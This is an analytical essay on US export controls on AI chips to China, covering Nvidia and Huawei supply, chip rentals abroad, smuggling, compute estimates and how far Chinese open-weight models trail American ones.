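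None of them said that China had enough chips. But David Feith, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls, exaggerated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Citing a list of Chinese statements collected by the researcher Konstantin Pilz, he told senators that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. That is true of Liang and mostly true of Lin, but Yao thinks the main problem is a shortage of people willing to take risks.

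Huawei is the company that speaks optimistically about compute supply. In August 2025 one of its executives said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions on compute, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In November its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told contestants at a programming competition to expect a surplus of computing power (Caixin Global, 2025). Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, so it benefits if customers believe they needn't wait for Nvidia. Ren's forecast hasn't come true in China so far. A year later, companies there were ordering far more chips than Nvidia could make for them.

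Another Huawei leader, Eric Xu, gave a more believable account of the controls in September 2025. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) reports that he said the controls had forced the company to build its own supply chain or risk becoming obsolete. His account supports Jensen Huang's argument that the controls helped Huawei grow, but it doesn't show that Huawei can meet China's demand.

### Tencent's changed answer

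In 2025 Tencent said that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business because it was keeping its AI chips for its own use. But on 18 November 2026, two days after the US restricted the renting of chips abroad, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts that the new rule wouldn't do much harm to cloud revenue. He said that Tencent's cloud mainly runs finished models and that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips can now do that work, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

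Tencent's results support Mitchell's reassurances, though he had good reason to offer them because the company's shares had fallen the day before. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reported that cloud revenue grew 35 per cent in a year and that the company had enough compute to rent more GPUs to customers.

On the same call, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule would probably slow the development of the company's next model. His statement is the more telling of the two because it was bad news for the investors he was talking to, although it could also help a Chinese company that wants sympathy from Beijing. Both men may well be right, since Chinese chips can run a finished model more easily than they can train a new one.

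Tencent's spending suggests that it doesn't have enough compute. Its capital expenditure was 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, down 24 per cent from a year earlier (Tencent, 2025), and 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. It also paid in advance for computing power. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, and would have been plus 16.9 billion without those payments. The payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, or about $13 billion, that quarter. Tencent counted them as operating costs rather than capital spending, so at least some of the money probably went on rented capacity.

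### What happened when Washington allowed the H20

In July 2025, the US government promised Nvidia licences to sell the H20 in China. Chinese companies had bought $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending that April. Nvidia told customers it could supply about 700,000 more, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

In August, Chinese officials told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, particularly in work for the government or national security, and to explain why if they chose Nvidia's chips over Chinese ones. The officials said they suspected the chip had hidden features that could track users. In September, the internet regulator ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders (The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies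 from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025)).

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that H20 sales might reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political problems eased, Fortune reported. Actual sales were about $50 million, or 1 per cent of that, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. Kress blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*).

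Competition can't explain most of this. Chinese chips didn't improve enough in six months to take 99 per cent of Nvidia's H20 sales, even if buyers had stockpiled some H20s in the spring. Chinese companies were also still testing the RTX Pro 6000D when the regulator stopped them, which they probably wouldn't have been doing if they had lost interest in Nvidia.

### The H200 and the $2.4 billion

On 8 December 2025, President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, a much better chip than the H20. The next day there were reports that Beijing would make buyers apply for permission and explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs (Geo News' *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (2025)). Officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, and considered making them buy Chinese chips alongside the imports.

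Reuters reported in January that Alibaba and ByteDance had placed orders for more than two million H200s. The two companies also discussed the proposed American licence terms with Nvidia, according to congressional disclosures described in Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China*.

Nvidia had hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China by mid-February 2026 (Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)). On 24 February, David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told a House committee that Nvidia hadn't yet sold any there (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Kress said that week that Washington had approved small amounts, but she didn't know whether China would let them in (Ma's *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to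 China* (2026)). In May, Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales to China, and Beijing had just blocked one of its gaming chips too (The Daily Upside).

Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that the total might be under 200,000. This guidance suggests that Beijing itself thinks Chinese chips fall short for training.

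Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping. Nvidia said only that the sales came from licensed Hopper chips, which include the H20 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*, 2026), though some news reports described the whole sum as H200 sales.

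These sales don't contradict the earlier zeros, because they came later. At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. That fits reasonably well with the reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales in that quarter.

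### Why rent in Malaysia?

Chinese companies can get around both governments' limits on chip imports by renting servers abroad and using them remotely. For example, a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys Blackwell servers and rents them to a Chinese company. The company's engineers in Hangzhou or Beijing send over their data and code, run the training remotely, and download the finished model.

This has big advantages for the customer over buying H200s. The chips are better. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a B300's processing performance at 3.54 times an H200's. The customer also doesn't need an import permit from Beijing, and until November 2026 it mostly didn't need approval from Washington either. It can start as soon as the operator has room, and pay over several years. The main drawback is that a foreign government can cut off its access, as Washington has now partly done.

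For about a year, some Chinese companies may have been able to buy advanced chips abroad instead of renting them. Feith told the Senate that when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it apparently also stopped enforcing the older limits on Chinese companies abroad, which the Biden administration had incorporated into that rule. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could then buy servers with Blackwell chips. BIS announced on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

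Nobody has published a reliable total for this trade. Nvidia's sales by country are little help, because Nvidia assigns each sale to the place where the customer receives the invoice. In the quarter to July 2025 it invoiced $10.1 billion in Singapore, up 80 per cent from a year earlier. But Fortune reported that, according to Nvidia, customers based in the United States accounted for 99 per cent of its revenue there from export-controlled data-centre chips.

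Jefferies forecast that the rental rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue a year, The Vanguard USA reported. That is about five to six times what Nvidia would have earned by selling licensed Hoppers to China at the October quarter's rate. The forecast is only a rough guide to Chinese demand, and overstates it, because the rule also affects other customers in South-East Asia. But Chinese companies probably still used far more new Nvidia computing power abroad in 2026 than they imported under licence.

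Lau said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Tencent said on its November call that companies now have less advanced computing power available, whether they had rented data centres abroad or built their own (HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*). Lau added that Tencent could still build overseas capacity that doesn't use GPUs, and might work with partners in other regions for the rest.

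### Would China buy, and can it do without?

Huang is right that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. Their spending on Nvidia products rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, although they were barred from buying its best chips for most of that time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

His December 2025 claim that China wouldn't accept degraded chips was wrong, or is at least out of date. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card much weaker than the H200, for over $35 billion. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that the companies want the cards mainly for inference, which Beijing wants them to run on Chinese chips. Buyers had earlier thought weaker Nvidia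 chips were poor value, but they changed their minds as computing power ran short and they lost hope of getting better ones (NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*).

The size of these orders exaggerates demand. Nvidia warned that customers might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, and a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to order ten times what it needs. At 5 to 10 per cent, the three companies would receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Beijing could also stop the deliveries, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D, which performs about as well as the ordered cards.

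Whether Huang's claim is right depends on whether "China" means the companies or the government. The companies would buy the chips, but the government decides how many they can buy, and it has allowed only limited purchases of the chips Washington permits.

Chinese companies can do some of their AI work without American chips. Tencent serves its cloud customers mainly with Chinese chips, and WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, uses over 100 trillion tokens a day. American chips are harder to replace for training. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, far above Nvidia's price even allowing for the rest of the server, so some buyers evidently have no good substitute.

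It was easier for Beijing to leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while its companies could get better chips. Feith suggested that China hadn't taken any by April because some officials may have wanted to push developers towards Huawei, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells or known that companies were already getting better chips by renting, smuggling and buying abroad. The rental rule now makes renting much harder. If Beijing lets the Hong Kong chips in over the next few months, it was probably relying on foreign data centres all along. If it leaves them there, it must be fairly confident in Huawei, or willing to let its AI companies fall behind for a while.

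## Have the controls limited China's compute and slowed its models?

Supporters of export controls expect America's advantage in computing power to grow and to give American developers a lasting lead. Jensen Huang's argument implies that Chinese chipmakers will soon replace Nvidia, and that Chinese models will roughly match American ones anyway. So far the supporters have been mostly right about compute, but the best Chinese developers are only a few months behind on models, which is closer to what Huang's argument implies.

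The controls have almost certainly reduced China's compute. It is far less clear how much they have slowed its models, partly because Chinese developers had some way to use good American chips for most of the past four years.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and gave it a slower but more plentiful kind of memory. The 950DT is for writing answers. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each one, so memory bandwidth (the speed at which memory supplies data) matters more. Epoch AI compared both versions with Nvidia's B300:

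| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4-bit operations a second** | 2 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| **Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second** | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| **Assumed price** | – | $20,000 | $40,000 |

At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chip could therefore be decent value for running finished models. Epoch AI thinks the gap is wider in practice than in these specifications, because Nvidia's software keeps its chips busier.

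In his June testimony to the Senate, Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, citing the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The current range is fair for raw speed, since Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, but it overstates the gap in memory bandwidth, where the B300 has only twice as much as the Ascend 950DT.

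Feith's forecast of a 17-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is reasonable for as long as Huawei's best chip is the Ascend 950. Epoch AI gets a similar figure, 17.5, which is roughly the gap between Nvidia's Rubin, at about 35 quadrillion operations a second, and the Ascend 950, at 2 quadrillion. But Huawei plans to double its speed to 4 quadrillion with the Ascend 960 in 2027. Epoch AI's central estimate for Nvidia's next chip, the Rubin Ultra, is 38 quadrillion, which would make the gap about 9.5 times. Feith's figure may therefore be nearly twice the actual gap once the 960 arrives.

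Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack links 72. On paper, a SuperPoD does about 17 times as much arithmetic as a rack of B300s, using 114 times as many chips. All 72 of Nvidia's chips can exchange data at full speed at once, whereas distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share connections. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with large systems, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well they work.

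### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei is further behind Nvidia in total computing power produced than in the speed of each chip. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By this measure, Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

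The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and calculated that Huawei's computing power would still fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It called these assumptions very aggressive, because the 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, as the Council had assumed.

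Feith also cited a lower estimate from IFP, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the 6.89 million the United States would make. IFP's percentage is lower partly because it compared Huawei with the whole American industry, which includes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

Huawei's biggest problem at the moment is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the company's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before American restrictions began or got from smugglers. SemiAnalysis was much more optimistic about processors, calculating in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions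 of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Both estimates may be right, because processors aren't much use for AI without suitable memory.

Huawei seems to be short of parts rather than customers, which is a problem for Huang's plan to keep it small by taking its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Chinese factories could barely keep up with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60 per cent, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew faster, more than doubling in the year to October.

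The gap will probably widen further when Huawei's stockpile of memory runs out. Epoch AI estimates that, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. That would still be progress for China's memory makers, whose 2026 output supports only about half a per cent. The total gap can therefore grow for a few years while China's own industry slowly catches up. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

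### Does China have plenty of compute?

China also has the chips it has imported. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China made itself. America therefore has about seven times as much as China. Huang's figure of 100 times is far too high, and the estimates Dwarkesh Patel mentioned to him, of Chinese compute at a tenth of America's, are much closer.

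Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output at nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and about 100 times in 2028. This comparison comes closest to Huang's number, and the gap is a reason to doubt his claim that Chinese suppliers can replace Nvidia.

National totals understate what Chinese companies can use, because a chip they rent in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. Countries other than America and China have about 18 per cent of the total. As an illustration only, if Chinese companies used half of that, their share would be 19 per cent, and America's advantage would fall to less than four to one.

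Huang's other claim, that China has plenty of compute, is true for some purposes. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, and its median estimate of their number implies that the country had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so China could have run hundreds of projects of that size at once. But Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 would have covered renting about a million chips, which suggests that all of China had only about twice as much compute as Anthropic alone.

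China's compute is also more scattered. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's big data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that the Huawei site will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

### How far behind are the models?

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. They are still a good guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they miss any better model that a Chinese company keeps closed.

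*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, then counted the days between their releases. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses a similar index from Epoch AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

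Other studies looked at hacking skills, including *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute and one by Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, used tests covering several fields. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on tests with public questions to results on tests with secret questions.

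| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | Several fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
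| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and secret tests is a good reason to be suspicious of the smallest lags. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. The hacking results are also more relevant than a general index to someone worried about cyberattacks.

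Raschka's figure also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grew to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. An average over several months, like the one Edwards and Emberson calculated, is less sensitive to release dates.

None of the measurements over time shows a steadily growing lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb measured a gap of nearly 10 months around DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and 2–3.5 months by mid-2026. The gap AISI measured in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's measure rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Comparisons over several years are shaky, though. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* points out that the tests that defined the best models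 in 2023 included simple multiple-choice questions, which are far too easy to distinguish between 2026 models.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in AI. American policymakers had taken comfort in those estimates, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported, but K3 topped a front-end coding test run by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described it as a true frontier model that Moonshot had built with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI.

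Mowshowitz was less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, he put the model at least four months behind and most likely six, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He thought much of the improvement came from the model's size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over four times as many as DeepSeek's V3.

Government testers found Kimi K3 weaker than the coding results suggested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI warned that its estimate of K3's hacking ability was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

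Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison noted before its weights came out. It did less well with ordinary users on Arena, which ranks models by blind votes between pairs of answers. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists K3 22nd and K3.1 Pro 29th in Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November. K3.1 Pro scored 45 points below the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer Gemini's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

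A customer might reasonably ignore a difference that small, but an intelligence agency looking for flaws in a power company's software might not. The Kimi models are good evidence that China is not years behind, but Fedasiuk's title overstated the case.

### Why is the model gap so much smaller than the compute gap?

Dario Amodei guesses that the compute needed for a given model falls fourfold a year. At that rate, Chinese developers would be about 17 months behind if their training runs used a seventh as much compute as American ones (log 7 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years). A lag of three months would imply that American runs use only 1.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and a lag of eight months would imply 2.5 times as much. So either the training runs are much closer in size than the national compute totals, or Chinese developers have other ways to improve their models, and probably both are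 true.

A developer needs one large cluster to train a model, not a large national stock of compute. Most American compute serves customers, runs experiments or belongs to companies that aren't competing to build the best model. Chinese developers could also train on Hopper chips they bought before the rules tightened, or on better chips in South-East Asia.

Being second takes fewer resources, too, because Chinese teams can copy methods from papers or infer them from finished products. Distillation also helps. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it. It might explain why K3 is relatively bad at hacking, since American companies try to stop their models from answering dangerous questions about hacking, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

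Chinese developers have also made real improvements in efficiency. Moonshot developed a way for each layer of a network to draw on the outputs of earlier layers, and one version matched a standard model with 20 per cent less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That is a compute multiplier of 1.25, about the size of the small ones that Amodei says every leading company finds regularly. Moonshot also claims that changes to the network's design made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. But American companies find multipliers too, and usually keep them secret. The Chinese improvements close the gap only if they are bigger than the American ones, or if American companies fail to copy them.

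### What a lag of a few months leaves out

Test scores don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. Tom's Hardware reports that K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips. At 64 chips per copy, all 320,000 of the Huawei 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would run 5,000 copies. Each copy can answer many people at once, but 5,000 is still a small number for a country of 1.4 billion people. Mowshowitz found that access to K3 was spotty when it launched.

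China's six leading AI companies also have only about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates. Low prices and weaker demand for business software probably explain some of the gap, so it isn't a measure of the chip shortage. But lower revenue limits what the Chinese companies can spend on the next generation of models.

The shortage of research compute that Alibaba's Lin Junyang complained about also takes time to affect models. Experiments that a company can't run in 2026 might have improved its models a year or more later, so a small lag in 2026 doesn't rule out a bigger one in the following years.

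Released models may also be a poor guide to what American companies already have. Raschka notes that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview.

Finally, models can improve more in some months than in others. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind the closed models and 84 days ahead of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. Yet it scores 31 points below the best closed model and only 14 points above Ergo. If progress keeps accelerating, a three-month lag could become a large difference in ability.

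### Chip controls and tool controls

Washington's controls on finished chips and on chipmaking equipment have different effects. Feith considers the clearest success to be the restrictions on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. The United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030. Washington's separate limits on high-bandwidth memory, introduced in December 2024, reduce the number of chips Huawei can finish.

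These measures would limit Huawei even if Nvidia could sell any chip to China. Huawei's purchases show how much it depends on foreign factories. In 2024 it got around the rules by buying about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI.

If Washington had restricted only tools and memory, China would have bought far more from Nvidia. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The two million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January 2026 would have roughly doubled the country's total compute and supplied more than twice as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. Even if the companies wanted only half of those chips, that half would have increased China's compute by about 50 per cent.

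If Washington had restricted only chips, Huawei would have had better chipmaking equipment and more memory. This would have helped it much more towards 2030 than at first, because chipmakers need years to master EUV. Chip controls therefore probably account for more of China's current shortage, and tool controls for more of the shortage that Epoch AI forecasts for the end of the decade.

China would probably have had less compute than America even without export controls. Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and all other countries together had about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, although most of them faced far looser rules than China. American companies spent more. The Chinese government also turned away some of the chips that the US government was willing to sell. Export controls therefore don't account for the whole sevenfold gap.

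The controls did help Huawei win customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least by rated speed, after Washington restricted the H20. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. That is good evidence of Beijing's ambitions, but it doesn't show that Chinese AI companies would have chosen to leave Nvidia.

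### Did scarcity make Chinese AI more open and efficient?

Controls might have helped Chinese developers indirectly by forcing them to do more with fewer chips. The most detailed evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who counted forks on GitHub, a code-sharing website, around major American policy announcements. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer can change. Forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects, and the difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips. Research shifted towards saving compute after 2022, including work on compressing models and adapting them with less compute.

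This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the controls were the cause. The comparison works only if Chinese and American activity would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and there are good reasons to think it wouldn't have. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip controls. Chinese developers couldn't officially use it, so they had a reason to work on open models whether or not they had enough chips. The Chinese government was also promoting open-source software well before 2022. Jin and colleagues describe their results only as associations.

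The effect on forks is also modest, about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. Because making a copy takes a few seconds, the increase shows interest in open models, not that the models got better. The paper's more useful evidence is that, for models of every size, the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the developer's original. A company short of compute can therefore benefit from releasing its model, because other people do some of the work of improving it.

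Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues more broadly that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations in Chinese open models, and that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare what Chinese companies did with what they would have done without the controls. They had other reasons to save compute, such as fierce price competition and less money than their American rivals.

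Any innovation the controls encouraged has also helped American companies. Moonshot published its experiments with the new connections between layers, so a developer with ten times as many chips can use the same method. Scarcity may have made Chinese researchers better at saving compute without giving them a lasting advantage over developers who have more of it.

### How much have the controls slowed the models?

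Access to chips doesn't fully explain how far a model trails the leaders. Amazon designs its own AI chips, runs one of the world's largest clouds and faces no export controls, but its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Moonshot evidently does something better than Amazon, with much less compute.

The controls could still have made an important difference. If they halved the compute in the largest Chinese training runs, then at Amodei's rate of improvement they set Chinese developers back about six months. That is twice the lag Raschka measured in December, so without the controls the best Chinese models might be level with American ones or ahead. But if the biggest runs used rented Blackwells, or if money was the real limit, the controls may have slowed them very little. Nobody outside these companies knows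 enough about their training runs to tell which is true.

The best direct evidence of a delay is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Other Chinese companies may since have done better. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If Chinese developers can routinely train such models on Chinese chips, losing access to Nvidia's will slow them much less than it slowed DeepSeek, though they will still need Huawei and its Chinese rivals to make enough chips.

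## Can exported chips be tracked?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power. In spring 2025, Nvidia and Anthropic were still arguing publicly about whether smuggling was a serious problem. In a 30 April post supporting the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors "in prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". An Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" and said that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025).

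Neither the false-belly story nor the lobster story involved AI data-centre chips. *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* (Combs, 2025) reports that the belly hid 202 Intel processors and the lobsters travelled with 70 graphics cards. Nvidia was right that nobody smuggles modern AI servers under their clothes. But Anthropic's post also mentioned shell companies and cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and smugglers can send large servers as ordinary freight.

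Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling method. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

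### What investigators have found

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two others with smuggling in a case involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. The charges are only allegations. Prosecutors had already brought cases against other smuggling rings over more than $160 million of Nvidia chips.

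Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary because nobody can count undetected shipments. Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, put the total at tens of thousands a year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for compulsory tracking, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, which would be $4 billion over a year.

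In October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that authorities and journalists had found only a tiny amount of smuggling compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That comparison leaves out undetected smuggling. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 and most were H100s, they supplied about as much processing power as the million H20s that Nvidia legally shipped to China that year.

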